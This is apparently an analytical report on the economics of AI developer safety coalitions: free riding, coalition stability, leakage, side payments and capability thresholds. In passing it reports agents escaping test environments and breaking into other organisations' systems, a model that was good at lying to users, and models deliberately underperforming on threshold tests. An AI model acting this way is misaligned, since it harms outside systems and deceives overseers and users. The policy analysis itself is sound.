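A coalition has the strongest incentive to account for risks to trust, because a customer frightened by one company's accident may avoid them all. In September 2026 Altman told a conference that any implication that some in the industry might "not do the right thing" makes people very scared, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Amodei said at the same event that it was tempting to attack a competitor after an accident, but that companies should look at their own records instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports Amodei's remark as an appeal to responsibility, which it may well be. A shared reputation would also lead a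 company to show this restraint, since publicising a rival's failure would damage its own business.

The written agreements are consistent with this. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the Accord's measures are meant to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in advanced AI systems.

But trust depends on what people know, so a company can protect it by hiding an accident as well as by preventing one, and hiding is often cheaper. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. The public has heard details of very few. A coalition whose main interest was reputation would have members report such incidents to one another and keep them from everyone else. So it matters whether the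 incident reports planned for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) will reach anyone outside the industry.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A large enough disaster of this kind would harm developers too. Askell and colleagues point out in a footnote that companies will take a failure into account if it also harms them or their customers, though they may still give it too little weight.

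The weight a coalition gives to a risk can be large and still too small. Suppose that five developers are worth $10 trillion together, and that a measure reduces by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would destroy them all (these numbers are invented too). To protect their own value, they would pay up to $100 billion. If the disaster would cost the world $50 trillion, the measure is worth $500 billion, and the companies count a fifth of that. If the disaster would cost $500 trillion, the measure is worth $5 trillion, and they count a fiftieth. The companies can't lose more than they are worth, so the share they count falls as the cost to the world rises.

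The joint bodies cover loss of control unevenly. The Paris call names it. The Accord requires companies to monitor their models' alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series on members' safety policies, lists three areas that belong in such policies. These are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "advanced autonomous behaviour", which includes AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them or improve themselves rapidly. But the report finds only that every member's policy covers at least two of the three areas, so some policies may leave this one out. None of the five workstreams on the Forum's website (biology, cyber, nuclear, security and safety frameworks) is named after loss of control.

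The leaders' own proposals go further than the Forum's work. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wants tests for "deception" capabilities before release. Coin Insider reports that Amodei's June plan for mandatory audits covers loss of control and automated AI research. This gap may have little to do with incentives. The Forum's report describes autonomous behaviour as entirely new and without established methods of assessment, and companies can hardly agree on standards for something that nobody knows how to measure.

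### Biological weapons

Biological attack is one of the two risks on which the industry agrees most readily. The harm alone doesn't explain this, since hardly any of the victims would be developers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that three leading AI executives, including Amodei and Hassabis, all cited dangerous cyber and bioweapon capabilities, but disagreed about who should regulate them.

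Developers probably guard against biological weapons partly because it costs them little. Few paying customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so refusing them loses little revenue, and even a small share of the harm from a major attack can exceed that loss. One attack traced to a chatbot would also bring strict rules for every developer. The Frontier Model Forum's report instead bases its justification on the nature of the harm. Forum members' policies concentrate on risks that a model increases beyond what existing tools already allow, that could cause severe harm on a large scale, that have a credible path to happening, and that could strike suddenly or irreversibly. Biological weapons meet all four conditions. The report adds that governments in different countries generally acknowledge these risks, which makes agreement easier.

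However, the condition that a model must increase the risk can defeat the purpose of a coalition. Suppose that five developers are each about to release a model that gives the same help to a would-be attacker. The first release adds $100 billion of expected harm, and each later one adds only $10 billion because the help is already available (again, the numbers are invented). A developer that expects the others to release their models will count only $10 billion of harm from its own. If all five reason this way, each counts $10 billion, although their releases together add $140 billion.

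The Frontier Model Forum's report calls this danger "risk creep". It explains that companies are reluctant to measure against a fixed baseline instead because that could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a company to lower its safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without those safeguards. A coalition that adopted one fixed baseline for all its members would remove this competitive problem among them. The Forum's report calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach.

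### Cyberattacks on outsiders

Developers bear a larger share of the harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, because their models are targets for theft and their products run on the same software as everyone else's. Even so, most victims of AI-assisted attacks will be hospitals, shops, local councils and individuals.

The Forum's scope covers "advanced" cyber threats, chiefly to critical infrastructure, and its report sets the threshold for catastrophic economic damage at tens of billions of dollars. By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in was minor, as would be the thefts of individual savings that may follow from cheap automated fraud. But ten thousand attacks that each do $2 million of damage add up to $20 billion, which reaches the threshold even though no single attack comes near it. The rule predicts that the Forum would omit these smaller attacks. A large attack on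 a power grid would damage the whole industry's reputation and bring new laws, whereas small attacks rarely make the news and victims often cannot tell which model the attacker used.

The Accord is an exception because its promise about models entering systems in unintended ways applies however small the damage. Mascellino connects this wording to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The companies thus made a promise about small harms after those harms had become public and embarrassing. But they had also only just learned how often such incidents happen, so the timing doesn't prove that reputation was the motive.

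### Jobs and power

When an employer replaces workers with an AI system, the developer earns a fee and the workers lose their wages. Askell and colleagues observe that the people who benefit from automation may be quite different from those it displaces. Other people gain some of what the workers lose, for instance through cheaper goods, so job loss is not a pure loss to society in the way that a cyberattack is. The workers' loss is still real, but no developer has a financial reason to avoid it, so a coalition of developers has none either.

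None of the five arrangements includes jobs in its stated scope, as the rule predicts. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* points out that Hassabis published his proposal a day after nearly 200 specialists had urged more study of AI's effect on jobs and the economy. His list of dangers contained cyberattacks, nuclear and biological threats, and control of self-improving systems. Anthropic's June proposals addressed displaced workers, but in a separate document from the one on testing. A defender of the joint bodies could reasonably reply that people who test models for dangerous capabilities know little about unemployment insurance. That is a good reason to handle jobs elsewhere, and it means outsiders should not expect a safety coalition to do it.

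Concentration of power is harder for a coalition to account for, because its members may be the ones who gain the power. CNA reports that Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging". A coalition that included every developer could concentrate power more than a small one, since customers would have no outside rival to turn to.

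Members have reason to fear that one of them will pull too far ahead. Askell and colleagues consider the possibility that AI progress comes in sudden jumps, leaving one company's system the equivalent of years ahead of the next. Such a company might use its lead to undermine competitors or seize resources. A coalition of rivals would have good reason to prevent that, and could do so by sharing research or limiting the leader's pace. It would have much less reason to object if all its members became very powerful together. A balance of power among a few companies would protect them better than it would protect anyone else, although Zuckerberg calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety".

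### Harm abroad

The share of harm that a developer takes into account depends less on how badly people are hurt than on what their government can do about it. When an OpenAI agent entered the Australian health statistics portal, the Australian government was large enough to respond with plans for binding rules, which a company that wants Australian customers has to take seriously. A poor country with few paying users has no such leverage.

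Fladgate reports that in September Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first time a developer had done this with a major model. Testing in Britain is voluntary, so the government had influence but could not insist. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports. The three executives in the Axios article would prefer the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

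People abroad still benefit from many measures that companies adopt for other reasons. A monitoring system that keeps an agent inside its test environment protects a portal in Canberra as well as one in Washington, even though the Accord is with a single government. People abroad are less protected when safety depends on local work, such as testing safeguards in a less common language or warning another country's authorities about an attack. Of the five arrangements, only the Paris call deals with liability for cross-border damage.

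### Paying for the response after a failure

Mengesha, of the University of Amsterdam, argues that developers and governments neglect what happens when prevention fails. Developers' safety policies contain tests, thresholds and rules for stopping a release, but little about how companies, infrastructure operators and officials would respond together to an accident. In a crisis, Mengesha writes, the crucial conversations will either take place for the first time or proceed without anyone knowing how the others intend to act. Hugging Face was in much the same position in July, when it had to respond to a break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.

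Mengesha explains the gap through the same mismatch between shares and costs. Many organisations benefit from being able to respond well, but the costs fall on the few that must slow their development, restrict their products or keep staff and equipment on standby. A company gains market share by moving fast, while the safety that comes from resilience goes mostly to other people. Companies in particular are also discouraged from publicly committing to act when a specific warning sign appears, because this limits their freedom in later negotiations with regulators and competitors. Warning signs are also expensive to maintain and easy to get wrong. False alarms damage credibility, and missed warnings let the harm accumulate.

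The share-of-harm rule suggests that standing response capacity should be even harder to fund than prevention. A developer that prevents its own accident avoids both the damage and the blame. Response capacity is useful mainly for accidents that others cause, and a company gains little by helping a rival's victims recover.

Mengesha also cites experiments in which players together had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they did not know exactly how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. The uncertainty made each player less confident that the others would pay. AI companies disagree about where the dangerous thresholds lie, so they may face the same difficulty. However, a game played by volunteers is only an analogy for decisions by large companies.

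The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of plausible emergencies chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans describing what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. Staff would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Participants with good plans could get easier access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act on its plan could forfeit a bond.

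Without these rewards and penalties, the registry would face the same incentive problem it is supposed to solve. Mengesha concedes that companies might file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that industry or officials might capture the process of choosing scenarios. Mengesha answers that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later, and that a group of developers could begin without waiting for a global agreement. This is plausible for simple measures, such as a common contact point for reporting rogue agents, which costs little and would have helped in July. It is less convincing for expensive standby capacity, because a company saves the most money by filing a plan and doing nothing. Mengesha also argues from the content of policies and the experience of other fields, without measuring spending on response, so the paper is better evidence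 for a likely cause of the gap than for its size.

### Do developers already bear enough of the risk?

All this assumes that developers bear too little of the harm they might cause. Many who write about AI regulation share this premise. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), for example, lists among its assumptions that developers' incentives "are not aligned with the public interest". Zuckerberg disputes this. In his September post, quoted at length in Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety*, he argued that people won't use agents that are misaligned with them, and that any developer that neglects alignment will fall behind. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) adds his point that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He said Meta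 had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking anyone else to do the same.

Companies sometimes make real sacrifices for safety without an agreement. Fladgate recounts that on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it was good at lying to users. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the system should work this way. He believes a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

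The argument works best for harm to customers. Askell and colleagues set out the conditions under which markets reward safety: buyers and the company must both know how safe the product is, and harm must cost the company money through lost sales, damaged reputation, fines or lawsuits. A model that lies to its users meets these conditions fairly well. Zuckerberg speaks of agents that are misaligned with the people who use them, but an agent that helps its user defraud a stranger is doing what that customer wants. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Drivers have a reason to demand good brakes, but the pedestrians in front of them were never Volkswagen's customers. Liability also cannot cost a company more than it owns.

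Some critics of the externality argument take the worst risks seriously and still reach Zuckerberg's conclusion. They reason that if AI might kill everyone, it would kill developers too, and nobody who understood that would race towards it. The main problem would then be ignorance of what AI will do, and the remedy would be research rather than making companies pay, as one would for an external risk. The hypothetical disaster above partly supports the critics, because each of its five developers is worth $2 trillion and would have reason to spend up to $20 billion to lower the risk by one percentage point.

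But a developer that shares the risk can still take too much of it if its share of the gains is larger. Suppose that releasing a model early brings the world $100 billion in benefits and $200 billion in expected harm. A developer that keeps 10% of the benefits and bears 3% of the harm expects to gain $10 billion and lose $6 billion, so it goes ahead despite an expected net loss to the world of $100 billion. The critics could answer that customers usually receive most of the value of a new technology. A developer that kept only 2% of the benefits and bore 3% of the harm would turn down some releases that were good for the world.

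Competition makes the first case more likely when the decision is about speed. If a rival would release a similar model three months later, the world gains only three months of earlier use, while the company that releases first may keep its customers for years. Most of its reward is business taken from the rival. The company also knows that stopping alone would barely reduce the danger, since others would continue, so it can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still see little benefit in stopping.

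Developers also disagree about how large the risk is. Huang called the warnings about AI irresponsible, and Zuckerberg finds it surprising that so many people who develop AI talk of doom. Bilal Chughtai, who used to work at Google DeepMind, believes that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it may be running out. Suppose the five developers with a 3% share each are considering a measure that costs $1 billion. Four of them estimate that it would avoid harm of $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion and $40 billion. Each would count at least $1.2 billion of that and take the measure. The fifth estimates $10 billion, counts $0.3 billion and refuses. If one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster, the most optimistic developer sets the level of risk for everyone. The critics are right that this is a problem of knowledge, but it gets worse as the number of developers grows,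 and better incentives for the other four would not solve it.

In September Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, the first time the heads of the four leading developers had all publicly supported one. This is some evidence against the view that private incentives suffice, because if they did, developers would have little use for rules that slowed everyone down, including themselves. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because endorsing a slowdown doesn't commit a company to one and, as Ferguson suspected, companies in the lead might welcome a rule that kept others behind them.

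The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are more credible on this point, since a slower industry could reduce their pay and hurt their career prospects. According to Axios, they want an international framework that could slow AI development. They are a self-selected group, but they know their companies well and evidently don't think the existing incentives are enough. Askell and colleagues expect that motives other than profit will almost always push companies towards caution, because the people who run them, invest in them and work for them care about the effects of their products. One important exception is a founder who believes that a competitor would build powerful AI recklessly. That founder has a sincere, unselfish reason to get there first, and the reason grows stronger the more dangerous the founder thinks the technology is.

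## How do membership and coverage change the incentives?

The five developers in the example took a $5 billion safety measure because they decided jointly, but nothing obliges them to do so. A developer can stay out of the coalition and still benefit when its members prevent harm. Each company therefore has to decide whether joining is worth the expense, which depends on how many others join and how companies not bound by the coalition's rules respond.

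### Why two join and three stay out

This example uses the same invented numbers as before. Each measure costs the company that takes it $5 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm worldwide, so it is worth $3 billion to each of the five companies. If k companies join and every member takes the measure, each member has a net gain of $(3k − 5) billion, while each non-member gains $3k billion at no cost.

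| Members taking the measure | Each member nets (invented, $ billion) | Each non-member gains (invented, $ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | no non-members |

A company acting alone would lose 2, so it does nothing. In a coalition of two, each member nets 1. If either left, the other would stop rather than lose 2, and both would end up with nothing, so neither leaves. In a coalition of three, each member nets 4, but a member that left would gain 6, because it would still benefit from the other two, who have reason to continue without it. It therefore leaves. Members of larger coalitions also gain by leaving, from 7 to 9 when there are four members and from 10 to 12 when there are five.

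A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no non-member gains by joining. The pair meets both conditions. A non-member that now gains $6 billion would net only $4 billion as the third member, so two companies act and three free ride. Expected harm falls by $200 billion, compared with $500 billion if all five acted, and the five companies' combined gain is $20 billion instead of $50 billion.

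These definitions come from research on price cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel to raise the price and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. In this model, the firms outside the cartel always earn more than its members. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1950 about the same problem with mergers, where other firms offer the organiser "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

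d'Aspremont and colleagues nevertheless proved that some stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. A firm that leaves produces more, which pushes the price down, and in a small industry the lower price can cost it more than the extra sales bring in. In their worked example the stable cartel has three members however large the industry grows.

In the safety example, leaving hurts a company only if the others then stop taking the measure. The stable size is therefore the smallest number of members for which the measure is profitable for them. If the measure cost $14 billion, it would take all five companies to make it profitable. Each would net $1 billion, and nobody would leave because that would end the agreement. All five would therefore join a coalition worth only $5 billion to its members, whereas only two join at the original cost, when a coalition of all five would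 be worth $50 billion.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly concluded that treaties, which no third party can enforce, achieve little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a linear prisoner's dilemma, the same general form as the example here, and found that even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others. The historical record roughly fits the theory. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, cites a later review by Barrett of existing treaties, which found very few that made countries invest much more in a global public good than they would have alone. Those that succeeded included penalties from outside the agreement.

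Stable coalitions tend to be small, but they don't have to be. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus that they are small rests on examples with particular formulas. The example here also assumes identical companies that decide once and can form only one coalition.

Allowing a second coalition changes the result. If A and B already act, C and D gain 6 each by free riding. If C and D form their own pair, all four companies act and each nets 7, so the second pair is worth forming. It is also stable, because if one company left, its partner would stop acting too, and the company that left would gain only 6. A single coalition of four would not be stable, because a company that left would still benefit from the other three. Nordhaus finds the same pattern among ten identical countries, which form five pairs.

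VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports a related result for climate talks. Negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, and emissions would still fall if those talks split into two or three competing treaties. Rival bodies for AI safety are therefore not a failure in themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes one that already exists, with more than 120 members and its own proposed guidelines. According to the theory, a group of that size can last if its terms require little of members, or if membership gives them something they could not get outside it.

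### When the risk moves elsewhere

Leakage is the part of a risk reduction that is lost because those not bound by the rules speed up or take over the activity. Suppose that a sixth developer, based abroad and unable to join, responds to each measure in a way that cancels half of the reduction. Each measure is then worth $1.5 billion to each of the original five instead of $3 billion. Three members would each pay $5 billion for a benefit of $4.5 billion, so the coalition needs four members, who each gain a net $1 billion. This coalition has twice as many members as the earlier one and costs twice as much, but it reduces harm by the same $200 billion.

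If the sixth developer cancels 70% of each measure's benefit, each measure is worth $0.9 billion to each of the five. Even if all five act, each pays $5 billion and gains $4.5 billion, so no coalition is profitable. Once the sixth cancels more than two-thirds, the five have no financial reason to act, although at 70% each measure still prevents $30 billion of harm for $5 billion.

The amount of leakage depends on the safety measure. When OpenAI contains its test agents better, no rival takes over the risk those agents posed to Hugging Face, so leakage is close to zero. But if five companies refuse to help someone build biological weapons, that person can turn to a sixth. If the sixth company's model is just as capable and has no safeguards, nearly all of the risk reduction is lost. People argue most about leakage from a slowdown, which probably falls somewhere between these cases.

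Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Bessent predicts leakage and judges that losing the lead would be worse than the dangers a pause could avert. Someone who accepted the prediction but rejected the judgement would want to know how quickly a rival would catch up.

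Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and less remains to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader's restraint therefore slows its rival too, which weakens Bessent's case.

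However, the 12 months are an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% follows from fitting the model to it. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. In the model, governments that restrain only their own companies can also increase the world's risk. A monthly ceiling on risk lowered the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raised the world's, so leakage was more than 100%. The ceiling slowed the leader late in the process, when systems were already very capable and the follower could catch up.

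Non-members may slow down when members do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. In the baseline, each spends half of its computing power on making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one company almost stops this research, the other two each cut their share to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low share would reduce it to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

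The rivals' reaction depends on how much the prize is worth compared with what a company keeps if it loses. When one of three evenly matched companies slows down a little, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times what a loser keeps, and speed up if it is worth less. With five companies the threshold is 15 times, so rivals are more likely to speed up when one company slows a little. The 75% and the 50% are inputs to this model, not findings. With a catastrophe probability of 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

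Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza show that in environmental treaties, too, the response of non-signatories determines the size of the stable coalition.

### Making full membership a condition

The agreement could be written to bind nobody until all five companies have signed. Each company would then choose between netting 10 if everyone signs and 0 if there is no agreement, so all five would sign. No company could free ride, as long as the other four would abandon the agreement if one refused.

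But the other four would lose by dissolving the agreement, since they net 7 each if they go ahead without E and nothing otherwise. E can expect them to go ahead, in which case it gains 12 by refusing instead of 10 by joining, and every company can reason the same way. Nordhaus makes the same objection to agreements that collapse after a single violation, since such punishments also hurt those who impose them. In this example, the only clause that four companies would certainly carry out is one that requires two members, and two would have joined anyway.

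The threat to dissolve the agreement becomes credible if the measure works only when every company takes it. If one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster, four companies taking the measure without the fifth would prevent nothing. Each of the four would lose $5 billion by going ahead, so it would make sense for them to dissolve the agreement. The outcome would be stable if all five acted or if none did, and the companies would mainly need confidence in one another. A full-membership clause therefore suits a pause on dangerous training better than it suits rules on testing, because each company's testing is useful whatever the others do.

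The threat to resume racing is also easier to believe than the threat to drop a useful precaution, because racing can be profitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. If the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, and at intermediate levels the firms may settle on either. The firms can pace without a government or signed agreement because each can see the other's progress and respond to it.

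This is more hopeful than the five-developer example, but it depends on assumptions that favour cooperation. There are only two firms, the same number that cooperates in that example, and firms that keep exactly to the pace of safety knowledge face no risk. However, the firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted losses to society.

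Companies could also promise to match one another. Suppose A promises to take one measure for every measure that B takes. If B spends $5 billion on a measure, A must do the same. Each company then gains $3 billion from each of the two measures, for a net gain of $1 billion. But once B has acted, A would save $5 billion and lose $3 billion by breaking its promise. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* finds that such promises are "cheap talk" if both sides are free to renege. Countries can rely on the custom that treaties bind those who sign them, while companies would need an enforceable contract.

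### Rewards for members and penalties for non-members

Once two companies are acting, a third that joins pays $5 billion and gets $3 billion back from its own measure, so it does better by $2 billion if it stays out, however many others have joined. A benefit reserved for members, or a penalty on non-members, worth more than $2 billion per company would therefore bring in all five and keep them there. If a developer abroad cancelled half of each reduction, the benefit or penalty would have to exceed $3.5 billion.

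Economists call a voluntary group that shares the costs and benefits of such a good a club. Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club: a shareable benefit, terms that leave every member better off, a way to exclude or penalise non-members with little loss to members, and a membership that nobody wants to leave. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of information about security flaws and jailbreaks easily meets the first condition, but exclusion is harder. A developer that doesn't hear about a jailbreak leaves its model open to attack, and members suffer some of the consequences. A certificate that business customers or insurers ask for would be a better reward for membership, because a company without one would lose sales without its models becoming more dangerous. The auditor standards planned for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could develop into something like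 this.

The theory of penalties is more detailed. Members of the climate club that Nordhaus proposes would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2%, on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, low tariffs induce high participation if the carbon price is at most about $50 a ton. If the United States stayed out, it would cause $16 billion of extra damage to other countries each year, and a 2% tariff would cost it $10 billion. The penalty is therefore about the right size to make a country internalise the harm it does abroad.

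The tariff has to apply to all imports because its purpose is to get countries to join. A duty on the carbon in traded goods alone would do little. For instance, American coal-fired power stations are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. Tariffs also have an advantage over threats to dissolve an agreement because the countries that impose them gain. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a precedent. According to *Earth stewardship*, it succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it.

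A coalition of companies cannot impose tariffs on non-members. Its members could refuse to do business with non-members, which would raise serious problems under competition law, or they could leave penalties to governments and large customers. Australia's planned rules for every frontier company operating in the country would work like a penalty on non-members if companies could comply by belonging to a recognised safety body. Such penalties only work on companies that want access to the market. Losing a major market would hurt Meta immediately, but a developer that gives away its models for anyone to download has less to lose, and users in the closed market might still get copies.

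### Side payments

The members could also pay others to join. If A and B firmly commit to act, a third member would raise each founder's net gain from $1 billion to $4 billion, while the newcomer would lose $2 billion compared with staying out. Each founder could pay the newcomer slightly more than $1 billion, and all three would be better off. Members could also pay a developer abroad. In the case with 50% leakage, four members net $1 billion each, and they would net $7 billion each if the leakage stopped, so together they could pay the foreign developer up to $24 billion to stop undoing their work. However, if a coalition is known to pay for good behaviour, other developers have a reason to seem reckless.

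Payments alone can't hold the full coalition together. Its five members have a total net gain of $50 billion, but each could gain $12 billion by leaving while the others continued, so keeping all five would take $60 billion. A contract must therefore bind the members, or at least the founders. Nordhaus adds that members may never settle how to divide the money. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and any other division is open to a similar challenge. This is one reason he prefers a single carbon price that applies to everyone.

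Paying rivals to wait works best when the payment removes the reason to hurry. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a company that launches an advanced system first, pays a fixed cost I, and gives its rival a share S of the system's value. Both companies suffer the same loss if the launch goes badly, so that loss doesn't affect their decision about who should launch first. Being first is better only if the system's value exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), where π is the probability that the launch goes well, which rises with the time spent on safety research. This threshold is 1.25 × I/π when the rival's share is 10% and 5 × I/π when it is 40%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches half.

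Two companies that split the proceeds equally would have no reason to rush. To make such a deal, they would need to agree on how to share their technology, put the agreement into legal form without first revealing their secrets, and check on each other without an arbiter. The paper argues that having few developers makes partners easy to find and violations easy to see, but does not remove the cost of making and verifying each deal. The calculation also assumes that companies will honour the split once one of them has a far more valuable system than the other.

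### Who is outside today's bodies

Existing and planned coalitions leave out several important developers. 李 reported that SAFA's first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta or most open-weight developers. Chinese developers have signed the Seoul commitments but belong to none of the American bodies.

SAFA's three founders may have more reason to cooperate than the companies in the example, where each member of a group of three gains by leaving. Real companies differ in size, and one that bore 6% of the harm would take the $5 billion measure by itself. The founders may also value the influence they would have over the standards. Some non-members are not strictly free riders. Meta signed the Accord, and Mark Zuckerberg says the company delayed a product for several months to work on safety. Meta would still share in any public trust that SAFA earned, without paying for the testing.

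Open-weight developers matter more for leakage, and especially for misuse. Axios reports that US companies and officials worry about Chinese open-weight models, which are closing the gap with the leaders and pushing advanced capabilities beyond any single government's control. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cyberattacks, a main concern of the joint bodies.

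These gaps limit what the members can achieve alone. A safeguard that stops criminals from misusing a closed model loses much of its value once they can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, which takes only months at the current lag. The members can still use those months to fix vulnerable software and warn likely targets. If members jointly delayed releases by three months or more, an open-weight model could be among the best available to the public, unless its makers also slowed down because they had less to copy. The true lag is probably longer than three months, because companies' best internal models are ahead of the ones they sell.

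Additional developers can also make the others race harder. In Gan's model of commercial competition, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. That version holds the industry's total risk fixed at any given speed, so each additional company bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of risk, individual companies may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

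The same model contains a surprising argument for openness. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would account for all the risk that its research added to the shared frontier. The companies would then slow to the pace that a coalition would choose. This argument doesn't extend to today's open-weight releases, which publish finished models but often keep the research behind them private. Gan also points out that published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Still, the result suggests that excluding open developers from planning a slowdown would be a mistake, since sharing research weakens the competition that makes companies hurry.

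### Capability thresholds for entry

SAFA may apply its standards to any model that reaches a capability threshold, whoever made it. The threshold spares small companies the cost of tests their models are very unlikely to fail, and focuses the standards on the few developers that create most of the risk. VoxEU's conclusion about negotiating with the largest emitters supports this approach.

Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. A fixed capability threshold eventually covers every developer. But a developer three months behind the leaders would reach it about three months after them, and the leaders alone would bear the burden of the standards until then. A relative threshold moves with the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum's definition, which allows a lag of about a year, would already include an open-weight model three months behind the leaders. Under that definition, the best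 Chinese developers are capable enough to qualify, though the Forum has other conditions for membership.

Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If crossing it costs $5 billion, a developer might improve safety by stopping training slightly short of it, or might evade it by making its model do badly on the tests. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be above the threshold, but it can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Standards for open-weight developers therefore have to apply before release, even when it is uncertain whether a model crosses the threshold. Critics see this as a barrier to smaller competitors.

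### Coverage of internal use

A coalition can include every developer and still leave much of their activity uncovered. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a rule requiring outside tests only before public release would not have applied. SAFA's plans centre on such tests, although its rules on reporting incidents could cover more. The Accord covers more here because its signatories are to monitor their models during training as well as use.

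Internal use matters more now that developers use their best models to build the next ones. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In September OpenAI said that a model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its newest release, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and Axios notes that this model was unreleased. If a coalition covered only releases, a member could keep every promise about its products while racing ahead internally. Risk would then leak from the covered part of the company to the uncovered part, even if non-members did nothing.

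Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to a case where a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes it more tempting to stop pacing. Two firms that could pace without an agreement when they saw each other's progress might race once that progress was secret. Coverage of internal use therefore matters even to a member that cares only about its own profits, since it can't safely hold back without knowing what capabilities its rivals have.

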